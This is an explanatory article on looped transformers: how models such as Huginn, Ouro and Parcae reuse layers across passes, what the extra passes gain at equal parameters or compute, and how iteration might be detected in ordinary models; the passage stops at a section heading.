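# Looped computation in transformers: whether middle layers iterate, and what that means for interpreting them

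## What does it mean for a transformer to loop?

A looped transformer is a neural network that runs its data through the same group of layers several times before producing an output. Most language models are instead ordinary transformers, which pass text once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers have built looped versions since 2018, partly to save memory and partly because some problems seem to call for repeating the same step. There is also evidence that ordinary transformers learn something like a loop in their middle layers, even though they weren't designed to. This matters for interpreting a model's internal states, because a layer that refines the previous layer's result should be interpreted differently from one that starts a new task.

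### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Every token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer updates that vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and the results of all the layers so far. An addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output layer turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these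 scores give the probabilities of the next token.

Write x(l) for the vectors of all the tokens as they enter layer l. An ordinary stack then computes

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

where f_l is the change that layer l makes, attention and feed-forward together. The subscript on f matters: layer 7 and layer 8 have different weights and may do quite different things. In the simplest looped transformer the subscript disappears,

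x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

and the same f acts at every step. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, write the contrast as F_L(…F_2(F_1(x))) for the ordinary stack against F_1(…F_1(F_1(x))) for the looped one. (Some models also rescale the residual stream itself between layers, and for those the plain sum is only approximate.)

All the layers add to one vector of constant size, so a researcher can apply the output layer early. This technique is called the logit lens ("logit" is the technical word for a score). Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use it in the usual way in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They take the state after a middle layer, put it through the model's final normalisation and output layer, and look at which token the model would have produced had it stopped there.

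### How a stack can imitate a loop

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same operation to its state, for example h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t)). If every layer in a stack of L layers applies this operation with the same weights, the stack computes exactly what the recurrent network computes in L steps. Liao and Poggio (2016) observed this about residual networks, the image classifiers from which transformers inherited their additive layers, in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. They also trained such networks with shared weights on a small image benchmark and found that they kept most of their accuracy.

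Laying out a loop as a stack in this way is called unrolling. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) then lets the unrolled copies differ, which gives a more general network that includes the unrolled loop as a special case. An ordinary transformer generalizes a looped one of equal depth in the same way. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a similar remark by Gurnee and colleagues, that a stack without a loop can imitate a recurrent network, one step per layer, until its layers run out. Gurnee and colleagues said they did not know whether depth in a transformer actually plays that role.

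A stack of layers can carry out at most one step of the recurrent network per layer. If each step takes the work of four layers, a 64-layer stack can carry out only 16 steps. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Transformers* that when each element of the input has to wait for the one before, a stack of any fixed depth is too shallow for some long inputs, whereas a loop can take more steps when the input is longer.

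Vision researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no task strictly needs recurrence, because any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward one. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but deny that it settles anything, because the unrolled network may be far too big for a brain or a chip. They also note that a deep stack often can't be folded back into a loop, since that works only if the same function is useful when applied repeatedly. The two positions are compatible. For a fixed number of steps, the loop and the unrolled network compute the same thing, but they differ in the resources they need and in whether they can run for more steps. Neither argument shows what a trained stack does with its layers.

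### One rule, four copies

Newton's rule for the square root of 2, for example, replaces a guess x with (x + 2/x)/2. The root always lies between x and 2/x, so their average is a good next guess. Starting from 1, the rule gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422; the true value is 1.414214 to six decimals. In the notation above, f(x) = (2/x − x)/2, and the three steps add 0.5, −0.0833 and −0.0025.

A loop stores this rule once and sends its output back to its input. A stack of four identical copies passes the number through each copy in turn and gives exactly the same results. In a stack of four *learned* copies, training might leave each copy with a slightly different weighting of x and 2/x, such as 48:52, 51:49, 49:51 and 52:48 instead of 50:50. By contrast, a fourth system could add four stored corrections regardless of x, using the amounts that Newton's rule would have added from a start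 of 1.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | End result from a start of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, or four identical copies | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41667 | 1.41422 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Four learned copies | 1 | 1.52 | 1.41994 | 1.41411 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Four stored corrections | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41667 | 1.41422 | 1.41421 | 2.41421 |

Iterative computation means applying nearly the same operation repeatedly, each time to the previous result. By this definition, the loop, the identical copies and the learned copies all iterate. The stored corrections do not, even though they produce the same numbers as Newton's rule when the starting guess is 1. You could not distinguish the stored corrections from Newton's rule with a logit lens, which shows only the intermediate guesses, but changing the starting guess reveals the difference.

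The word "nearly" is imprecise. The case of 48:52 is uncontroversial, but there is no natural point at which slightly different copies become different operations. Engineers have deliberately built models that fall in between. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes one such family, Relaxed Recursive Transformers, in which every depth uses the same weights plus a small correction of its own.

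A loop can run for more steps than any fixed set of copies. Starting from 100, four copies of Newton's rule reach only 6.36, while a loop can continue to the ninth step, which comes within 0.00001 of the root. Someone with four identical copies could run the whole stack again, but with learned copies it is less clear what to run again or whether the result would be any good.

### Three things called recurrence

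The word "looped" properly refers to weight sharing in depth, where the model applies the same weights at successive depths while it processes a single token. Reading the model's code is enough to establish this, without an experiment. Liao and Poggio explain that during training, the shared copies start with equal values and each update uses the sum of the gradients (the directions of improvement) from every place where the weights occur. The copies therefore stay identical, so one set of weights has to serve all depths.

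Layers can also have separate weights and still behave alike, as the four learned copies do. This is an empirical claim about a trained network, and it is older than today's language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that in deep image classifiers the first layer in a run of successive layers makes a rough estimate of some features and the later ones improve it, rather than building ever more abstract features. They drew on earlier findings that removing almost any single layer from a trained residual network did little harm, while removing any layer from an older 15-layer design without additive connections raised the error to about 90 per cent. They also drew on the finding that shuffling layers in a 110-layer residual network often raised the error only slightly.

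Greff and colleagues then ran their own test on a 50-layer network with 5,000 images. In three of its four groups of layers, the estimates were right on average and their spread narrowed with depth, but the last group was off. This only suggests iteration, because the estimates were compared with the feature at the end of the group, and any process seems to converge when measured by its distance from where it finished. Shuffling also has a weakness as a test, since the four stored corrections in the table give the same total in any order even though they do not iterate.

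In the remaining sense, a transformer loops when it generates text. Every language model, looped or not, produces a token, appends it to the input and runs again. To avoid repeating earlier computation, it saves two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer in the KV cache. At each layer, attention uses the keys and values computed from earlier tokens' states as they entered that same layer. Information therefore moves to later tokens and up through the layers, and only the chosen token returns from the top of the model to the bottom.

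Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, warn that these kinds of recurrence are easily confused. In one of their examples, a man takes his fishing pole to the bank. A model may settle on "river bank" only at a deep layer, so the shallow layers processing the next words can't use that decision. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, avoids this problem because the written tokens are fed back in at the first layer. Looping in depth doesn't avoid it, because if a model has to update a running record at every token, each new version must sit higher in the stack than the last. Extra passes allow more updates, but still a limited number. *Turbo Connection* (2026) proposes a design for this case that is recurrent across the sequence, from one token to later ones, and contrasts it with the Universal Transformer, which is recurrent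 in depth for each token separately.

### The parts of a looped model

Few recent designs loop every layer. The common arrangement has a prelude of a few layers that run once at the beginning, a looped block of consecutive layers that runs several times, and a coda of a few layers that run once at the end. One run through the looped block is a pass, which papers also call a loop, a recurrence or an iteration. Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so 2 layers run 8 times make 16 virtual layers. Zeitoun and colleagues list universal, recursive and recurrent-depth transformers as names for the architecture, and all of these loop in the sense above.

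The depth of such a model is the number of layers in the prelude, plus the number of layers in the block times the number of passes, plus the number of layers in the coda. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models with a depth of 20, made up of 2 prelude layers, 16 virtual layers and 2 coda layers. The 16 virtual layers are 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times, and these models have about 61, 41 and 31 per cent, respectively, of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width and depth. Looping reduces the number of stored weights, but each pass still requires the full arithmetic of the block. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that each pass in a standard looped model also keeps its own KV cache, so the memory used for context grows with the number of passes.

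Many looped models also use input injection, which gives the block the encoded input again at every pass. Newton's rule for the square root of a number a shows why this can be useful. The rule replaces a guess x with (x + a/x)/2, so x changes at each step, but every step needs the original a. A block that receives only its own last output would have to preserve a within x, whereas input injection supplies a fresh copy. In the usual mechanism, which Blayney and colleagues describe, the model joins the prelude's output and the current state end to end, uses a learned matrix to bring the double-length vector back to normal size, and runs the block on the result. In such models the state before the first pass is typically random numbers, much as Newton's rule can start from almost any guess.

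### Where the idea came from

The Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues was the first transformer of this kind. At every step, it updates the vectors at all positions in parallel, using the same attention weights and transition function, and adds a signal that marks the position and step number. With a fixed number of steps, it is equivalent to an ordinary transformer whose layers all share the same weights. It can also stop early for each token separately. On a set of simple reading puzzles, the model took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three, though the spread within each group was wide. On English-to-German translation, it beat an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters by 0.9 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Early stopping made translation slightly worse.

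A year later, *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shared one set of weights across all layers of BERT, Google's text-encoding model, to save storage. Its 24-layer version had 18 million parameters, compared with 334 million in BERT-large, though a small part of the difference came from shrinking the table of token vectors. A much wider version with about 70 per cent of BERT-large's parameters outscored it on language-understanding tests, but took about three times as long to train on the same data. The paper did not claim that the model reasoned by repetition, and the vectors had not converged even after 24 applications of the layer.

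Researchers continued to develop the idea in theory. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that a looped transformer of constant size can simulate arbitrary programs, and that Yang and colleagues' looped transformers matched ordinary ones at learning from examples in the prompt with less than a tenth of the parameters. According to *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), Giannou's group also moved looping from the two-part design of the Universal Transformer, which had separate networks for reading and writing, to the single decoder that present language models use. Interest revived in 2025, when Saunshi and colleagues argued that passes through a loop can act as unspoken steps of reasoning. Two other groups that year trained looped language models with billions of parameters, Huginn and Ouro, which Wang and Reid and most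 other recent investigators have used as test cases.

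## How are looped language models built, and what do extra passes gain?

Huginn runs a small core of layers a variable number of times between a prelude and a coda, while Ouro runs its whole stack four times and has a learned gate that can stop it sooner. Both score well for their number of parameters, but they do several times more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model of the same size. The gain from looping therefore depends on whether a comparison holds parameters or arithmetic equal.

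### Huginn: a small core, run many times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn-0125 with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two in the prelude, four in the looped core and two in the coda. At 32 passes, the core executes 128 virtual layers and the whole model has a depth of 132. The computation has four steps:

1. The prelude turns the text x into vectors, e = P(x).
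2. The state s(0) starts as random numbers.
3. The core computes s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for each pass i from 1 to r.
4. The coda turns s(r) into probabilities for the next token.

The e in R is the input injection. In small models, adding e to the state worked as well as concatenating the two vectors, but concatenating worked better at full size. The random starting state encourages the core to reach a state that depends on the text and not on the starting point.

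For each training step, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random, with an average of 32, usually somewhat fewer and occasionally many more, so the core has to produce a state that the coda can use after any number of passes. Tracing errors back through more than a hundred layers takes a great deal of memory, so they trained Huginn with truncated backpropagation, which traces errors through only the last eight passes. The core still learns because every pass uses the same weights, and the prelude still learns because its output e enters at every pass.

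Two training runs failed before one worked. In the first failure, the states of different tokens became more alike with each pass until the model had the same vector for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was the same after one pass as after 32. A model built with a loop therefore may not use it after training.

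The successful run used 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent, Huginn scored 23.3 per cent with 4 passes, 24.9 with 8, 29.2 with 16 and 31.4 with 32. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 34.8 per cent with 32 passes and written reasoning, and zero with a single pass. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice the parameters and three times the training text, scored 28.4 on MMLU and 6.1 on GSM8K, but the later OLMo 2 scored about 60 on both. Huginn needs only the storage of a small model, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as much arithmetic as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

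The number of passes that help also depends on the prompt. On a set of school science questions, Huginn's accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

### Ouro: the whole stack, four times

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro at ByteDance and several universities on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times Huginn's total. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion version has 48. The output of the last layer goes back into the first, with no separate prelude or coda and no input injection. Training began with eight passes, but the loss became erratic, so Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four, which gives 96 virtual layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. They made the larger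 model by duplicating the layers of the partly trained smaller one.

Ouro's training uses deep supervision: after every pass t, the output layer predicts the next token, which gives a loss ℓ(t). An exit gate, a small learned function of the current state, gives a probability λ(t) of stopping at that pass. The chance of reaching pass t and stopping there is

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(t−1)) × … × (1 − λ(1))

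and the last pass takes whatever probability is left. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 at the first three passes. The model then stops at pass 1 with probability 0.1, at pass 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, at pass 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, and at pass 4 with the remaining 0.18. In use, the model doesn't draw at random but stops once the running total reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it at pass 2 in this example, and a threshold of 0.9 at pass 4.

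Training minimises the average loss over the passes, minus a bonus for spreading the exits:

Σ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p)

Here H is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when all passes are equally likely, and β sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, the model ends up always using all four passes. Later passes predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them, which gives them more training and improves them further. In a final stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only where another pass had reduced the loss by more than a small amount.

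With an average of 2.5 passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model with this gate reached about 66 per cent on MMLU, close to its score with all four passes. A much simpler rule, which stops when the state barely changes between passes, came within one or two points of the gate. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) disputes that the gate responds to difficulty. It finds that most tokens exit at pass 2 or 3 and that neighbouring tokens mostly exit at similar depths. It attributes this to the entropy bonus, which pulls every token towards the same even spread across passes. The two results are compatible because a gate can save compute on average even if it poorly reflects how hard each token is.

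Zhu and colleagues compare Ouro with larger ordinary models. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 78.9 on GSM8K and 82.4 on a harder mathematics set, MATH500, against 72.9 and 59.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. On MMLU it scored only 67.4, against Qwen's 73.2. Ouro got these scores with much less training text than Qwen's 36 trillion tokens. But the two models had different training data, and four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more compute per token than one pass through 4 billion. The comparison shows that a small looped model can be good at mathematics, but not how much of that comes from the loop.

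### Retrofitted models, Parcae and Hyperloop

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, convert ordinary models that have already been trained. From TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, they keep layers 1 to 4 as the prelude, 11 to 18 as the looped block and 19 to 22 as the coda, and discard layers 5 to 10. About 73 per cent of the parameters remain, not counting the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. They then add Huginn's random start and input injection and continue training, gradually raising the average number of passes so that early training takes less compute. After 120 billion tokens, a looped model made from Llama layers was still well ahead of one that had started from random weights. They extrapolate that the second model would need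 at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

Parcae changes how the old state enters the next pass. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e)

where h is the state, e is the injected input and R is what the layers contribute. If A enlarges the state, repeated passes can make it explode. A factor of 1.1 more than doubles a number in eight passes, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to 43 per cent. Parcae allows only factors between 0 and 1, one for each entry of the state vector. It also normalises the injected input and trains on different numbers of passes within the same batch. With these changes, training succeeded at learning rates at which Huginn's design failed.

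Hyperloop, by Zeitoun and colleagues, widens the channel between passes to four parallel residual streams, each of which starts as a copy of the prelude's output. Before each of the three passes, small learned functions combine the streams into one vector for the block to work on. After the pass, they set how much of each stream to keep and how much of the new result to add to it. These functions differ from pass to pass, so the same block can have a somewhat different effect each time. They add at most 300,000 parameters to models with hundreds of millions.

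### The order of repetition

A stack of four layers, A B C D, can run twice in two ways. Repeating the whole stack gives A B C D A B C D, and repeating each layer in place gives A A B B C C D D. A middle block can also repeat either way, so a six-layer model can run A B C D C D E F or A B C C D D E F. Both orders take the same compute, but only repeating the whole block lets earlier layers use the output of later ones. In the four-layer example, A's second pass then runs on a residual stream that includes B's output, whereas repeating in place finishes both passes of A before B begins.

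*How to Loop Your Transformer*, a study from Meta, compares these orders in models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In its smaller models with two passes, repeating each layer in place was sometimes as good as the alternatives. From about 300 million parameters, repeating whole groups of layers was more reliable. Looping the entire stack gave the lowest loss for a given number of parameters, but looping only the middle third worked better when training compute was scarce. The middle-third result fits the common arrangement of prelude, block and coda, while the full-stack result may explain why Ouro's developers, who wanted the most from few parameters, looped everything.

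### Gains at equal parameters

With equal parameters and training text, looped models usually score higher than ordinary ones, as expected given that they do more computation on each token. Geiping and colleagues trained a version of Huginn that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8 per cent on GSM8K and 46.4 on a set of easy science questions, against 9.0 and 53.6 for Huginn with 32 passes. Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae, which used eight passes, with ordinary transformers of four sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Parcae's combined score on a standard set of benchmarks was 28.4, against 25.5 for the ordinary model. Parcae with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, almost as high as the ordinary model with 1.3 billion.

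The extra passes don't seem to let a model store more facts. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters to memorise invented biographies, and models with one pass and with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Geiping and colleagues suggest that Huginn, too, reasons well but has memorised little, because its score on a science quiz rose from 38.2 to 49.2 when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. This is weak evidence, though, because Pythia-12B, which isn't looped, improved more on the same test, from 35.4 to 48.0.

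### Gains at equal compute

One fair way to test looping at equal compute is to compare a looped model with an ordinary one that replaces the repeated layers with new layers that have their own weights. Zeitoun and colleagues did this with models that loop a middle block three times. In each row below, all three models have the same depth and train on the same number of tokens, so they use about the same compute, but the ordinary model has nearly twice as many parameters as the looped ones. The figures are perplexities.

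| Parameters, ordinary / looped | Training tokens | Ordinary | Plain loop | Hyperloop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 238 million / 136 million | 12.5 billion | 14.65 | 14.85 | 14.40 |
| 238 million / 136 million | 100 billion | 12.15 | 12.56 | 12.19 |
| 991 million / 579 million | 50 billion | 10.19 | 10.02 | 9.65 |
| 2.02 billion / 991 million | 100 billion | 8.60 | 8.68 | 8.49 |

The ordinary model, with unshared layers, had lower perplexity than the plain loop in three of the four rows. Hyperloop did better than the ordinary model in three, but its lead disappeared when the smallest models trained for much longer. Adding parallel streams to the ordinary model also lowered its perplexity slightly in every row but the second, though Hyperloop still did better except in the longer training run. On question-answering tasks, the plain loop scored slightly higher on average than the ordinary model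 at all three sizes, even where its perplexity was worse. Sharing more of the depth raised perplexity. With a constant depth of 16, the smallest plain loop's perplexity rose from 14.85 with four layers run three times to 15.76 with two layers run six times.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* also finds that unshared layers use compute better. Giving each pass its own small correction helped little with two passes but clearly helped with four or eight. In a 300-million-parameter model, these corrections added at most 4.3 per cent to the parameters outside the token tables, while doubling the depth with new layers added 51 per cent. The model with new layers had the lower loss at similar training compute.

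Another option is to keep the ordinary model small and train it on more text. Looping does better than this, at least once the model has already seen a lot of text. Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae with a one-pass version of itself that spent the same compute on additional tokens. At 140 million parameters, the one-pass version had better benchmark scores at the two smallest compute budgets, the lead switched at the middle budgets, and looping won at the two largest, scoring 16.2 against 15.0 at the highest. At 370 million parameters, looping started behind and moved ahead as the budget grew. The Meta researchers also found that models with two passes, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, reached a given loss with less compute than ordinary models trained on 160. Four passes gave a smaller gain. These results favour looping when a model's size can't grow, as on a phone, but they don't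 show that a looped model beats a larger one.

The effects of retrofitting depend on the subject. McLeish and colleagues continued training converted and unconverted models on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. At equal training compute, the looped models matched the unconverted ones early on and then overtook them on mathematics. General ability was harder to keep. After 26 billion tokens of mixed text, a looped TinyLlama with 32 passes scored 52.0 on GSM8K, against 46.2 for the unconverted model, but it scored 52.7 against 61.2 on easy science questions and did worse on most other non-mathematical tasks. Adding 26 billion tokens of general text before the mixed text reversed these losses and put the looped model ahead on nearly all tasks. These comparisons match training tokens but not compute, so they show that general ability can survive conversion, but not that conversion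 is the most compute-efficient way to improve it.

### When more passes stop helping

Ouro trained with four passes, but nothing prevents it from running more. Zhu and colleagues tried up to eight:

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6 billion, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
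| 2.6 billion "Thinking", OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

The gains shrink quickly, and passes beyond the fourth lower scores. The drop is mild on multiple-choice questions and severe on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems for which the "Thinking" version writes long solutions. Small errors at each token could build up over such a solution. The steep rise from one pass to two exaggerates what looping adds, because Ouro was trained to use four passes. A model trained for a single pass would do better with one pass than Ouro does.

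Models that train with varying numbers of passes seem to tolerate extra ones better. The retrofitted TinyLlama trained with an average of only four passes, yet still scored 51.2 on GSM8K with 32, compared with 26.5 with one. Tolerance isn't the same as continued improvement, however. In Parcae, the loss after T passes follows

loss(T) = floor + Z × exp(−z T/μ)

where μ is the average number of passes in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. When T equals μ, the last term has the same value whatever μ is, so a model trained with 12 passes needs about 12 to come as close to its floor as a model trained with 6 comes after 6. The floor is lower for the model trained with more passes, but neither model can get below its floor by running longer. Prairie and colleagues observed that gains levelled off near the trained number at all four model sizes.

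Training with more passes doesn't always help. In the Meta study, models with 70 and 100 million parameters improved up to about 16 passes, but at 32 many became worse or unstable. Models trained on less text reached this limit at fewer passes.

### What a loop can compute in principle

Despite these limits, loops are very powerful in theory. Giannou and colleagues proved that a looped transformer of constant size can run arbitrary programs. In their construction, the input serves as the computer's memory and holds both the instructions and the data. Each pass through the block executes an instruction and writes the result back to memory. The proof requires weights set by hand, an input long enough to hold the program and its data, and a loop that runs for as long as the program needs. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text would find them, and a model limited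 to four passes doesn't meet its conditions.

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared a block of k layers looped L times with an ordinary model of kL layers. The ordinary model can always match the looped one, since it can hold L copies of the block, but the reverse isn't true in general. They argue that the looped model can nearly match the ordinary one on many reasoning problems, because an algorithm that repeats one step can solve them. This assumes that such an algorithm exists and that k layers are enough for one step. Adding long numbers meets these conditions, since the same rule applies to each column, but recalling a thousand unrelated facts does not. Zeitoun and colleagues report that in language modelling, Saunshi's looped models had worse perplexity than unlooped ones of equal depth but did better on certain kinds of reasoning.

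Zhu and colleagues tested the same comparison on nested arithmetic. The model has to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing intermediate steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8 per cent right. Three layers looped four times, which gives the same depth with a quarter of the layers, got 92.2 per cent, while the same three layers run once got 11.0 per cent. The 12-layer model could have represented the looped solution but didn't learn it within the training budget. However, six layers looped twice did no better than the 12-layer model on these expressions, and slightly worse on shorter ones.

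Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate T steps of written chain of thought with T passes. Each pass sends whole vectors to the next rather than a single token, so it can in principle carry at least as much information as a written step. But a written chain also keeps every earlier token available to later steps. A loop can do the same only if its input has spare positions for storing intermediate results. The theorem again shows only that suitable weights exist. It also uses one pass for each written token, and a real chain of thought may have thousands of tokens, so it gives little reason to expect four or even 32 passes to replace a chain that long.

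So far, extra passes have worked as an addition to chain of thought, not a replacement for it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) instructed Huginn to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, then increased the number of passes. Its accuracy stayed well below what it reached with written steps, which was 24.9 per cent by strict marking and 38.1 per cent by lenient marking. Huginn is one fairly weak model, so others might do better, but Ouro's best mathematics scores also come from a version that writes out its reasoning.

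### The cost of running a loop

In an ordinary loop, each pass has to wait for the one before it, so the time for the looped part grows in proportion to the number of passes (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The KV cache grows in the same way, but Ouro can reduce it while generating an answer by keeping only the keys and values from the fourth pass. This cuts the cache memory to a quarter and lowers the GSM8K score only from 78.92 to 78.85. Keeping only those from the first pass lowers the score to 18.73. Ouro still needs separate keys and values for all four passes when it processes the prompt.

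Parallel Loop Transformers reduce the waiting time. Each pass after the first takes a fresh copy of the current token's vector and the previous pass's result for the preceding token, rather than for the current one. That result is already available, so all the passes for a token can run at once. *How to Loop Your Transformer* finds that the original version loses much of the benefit of looping, partly because one of the two inputs can be much larger than the other and mask it. When the Meta researchers normalised the inputs separately and trained the model to mix them, a 1-billion-parameter model with two parallel passes had a lower loss than one that looped its whole stack in the usual way.

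These costs matter most to companies that serve many users, but none has publicly confirmed deploying a looped frontier model. ByteDance has openly released Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and Meta has described looped models with up to 1 billion. These are small research models, so they don't show whether either company, or any other, uses a loop in its largest products.

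## How can iteration be detected in a model that was not built to loop?

In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to infer iteration from how the layers behave. They need evidence that successive layers apply nearly the same operation, each to the result of the one before. The tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are comparing the states at different layers; skipping, swapping or repeating layers; training a few shared layers to replace many; reading the intermediate results; and changing an intermediate result to see whether the later steps change accordingly.

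The earlier square-root example shows why one test is rarely enough. The table shows how four copies of Newton's rule, which iterate, and four stored corrections, which don't, respond to several tests. Both start from a guess of 1, and the figures are the end results.

| Test | Four copies of Newton's rule | Four stored corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Skip step 2 | 1.41422 | 1.49755 |
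| Swap steps 1 and 2 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Use step 1 again in place of step 2 | 1.41421 | 1.99755 |
| Fit one shared rule to the guesses and run it four times | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Change the guess after step 1 to 2 | 1.41422 | 1.91421 |

Swapping steps and fitting a shared rule both fail to tell the two systems apart.

### Similar states and similar updates

The cheapest test compares the residual stream at different layers, usually by cosine similarity:

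cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) computed it between the states of every pair of layers in a range of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In all of them, the layers fell into a few groups of neighbours with similar states.

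High similarity between the states before and after a layer is weak evidence of iteration, because each layer adds its result to a stream that it otherwise leaves unchanged. Suppose a layer adds a vector one hundredth as long as the state and perpendicular to it. The cosine between the states before and after is 0.99995, whatever the layer computed. Two such layers could do unrelated work and still look almost the same, because both are close to the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged.

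Similarity can also mislead about which layers a model needs. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured it by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two layers arrange a set of inputs in the same pattern. In Amber-7B, an open language model, removing the two neighbouring layers with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair with the lowest CKA raised it only to 26.9. CKA was a better guide in the other six models they tested, so it carries some information, but it measures the states and not the operations that produced them.

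Researchers can instead compare the updates, x(l+1) − x(l), which leaves out the part of the state that both layers inherited. But this can miss a real loop, because the same rule can produce very different updates. When Newton's rule approximates √2 from a starting guess of 1, it first adds 0.5 and then subtracts 0.0833. In trained looped models, *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* finds that successive steps become smaller and closer to perpendicular.

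### How cosine similarity can mimic convergence

A state can seem to settle because it is getting longer. Blayney and colleagues showed this in 12-layer looped models with random weights, run with and without input injection. One version used pre-norm, which normalises the input to each attention or feed-forward step but never the residual stream. Without input injection, the length of this version's state grew without limit, and each new contribution became small by comparison. The state had a high cosine similarity to its supposed fixed point but never reached one.

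A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose every pass adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After n passes the state has length √n, and its cosine similarity to the next state is

√(n / (n + 1))

The cosine similarity between successive states can approach 1 even when the states are not converging. Suppose the state starts at zero and each pass adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosine similarity between the current state and the next is 0.71 after one pass, 0.95 after nine and 0.995 after 99, but the distance between them is always 1. Plotting this distance and the length of the state shows that the similarity rises because the state is growing. Blayney and colleagues used distances when they tested trained looped models for fixed points.

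In DINOv2, an ordinary transformer for images built by Meta, Jacobs and colleagues found that the states grow steadily longer with depth. They therefore rescaled every state to length 1 and reported that the directions converge. Growth alone could produce some of that convergence, but not all of it, because the token that summarises the whole image turns sharply in the last layers, and the speed of turning changes abruptly at the boundaries between groups of layers. They also added a small random vector to the state and found that its direction drifted back towards the undisturbed path. This is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states would also shrink if the later layers did not respond to the added vector and just kept lengthening the state.

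### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

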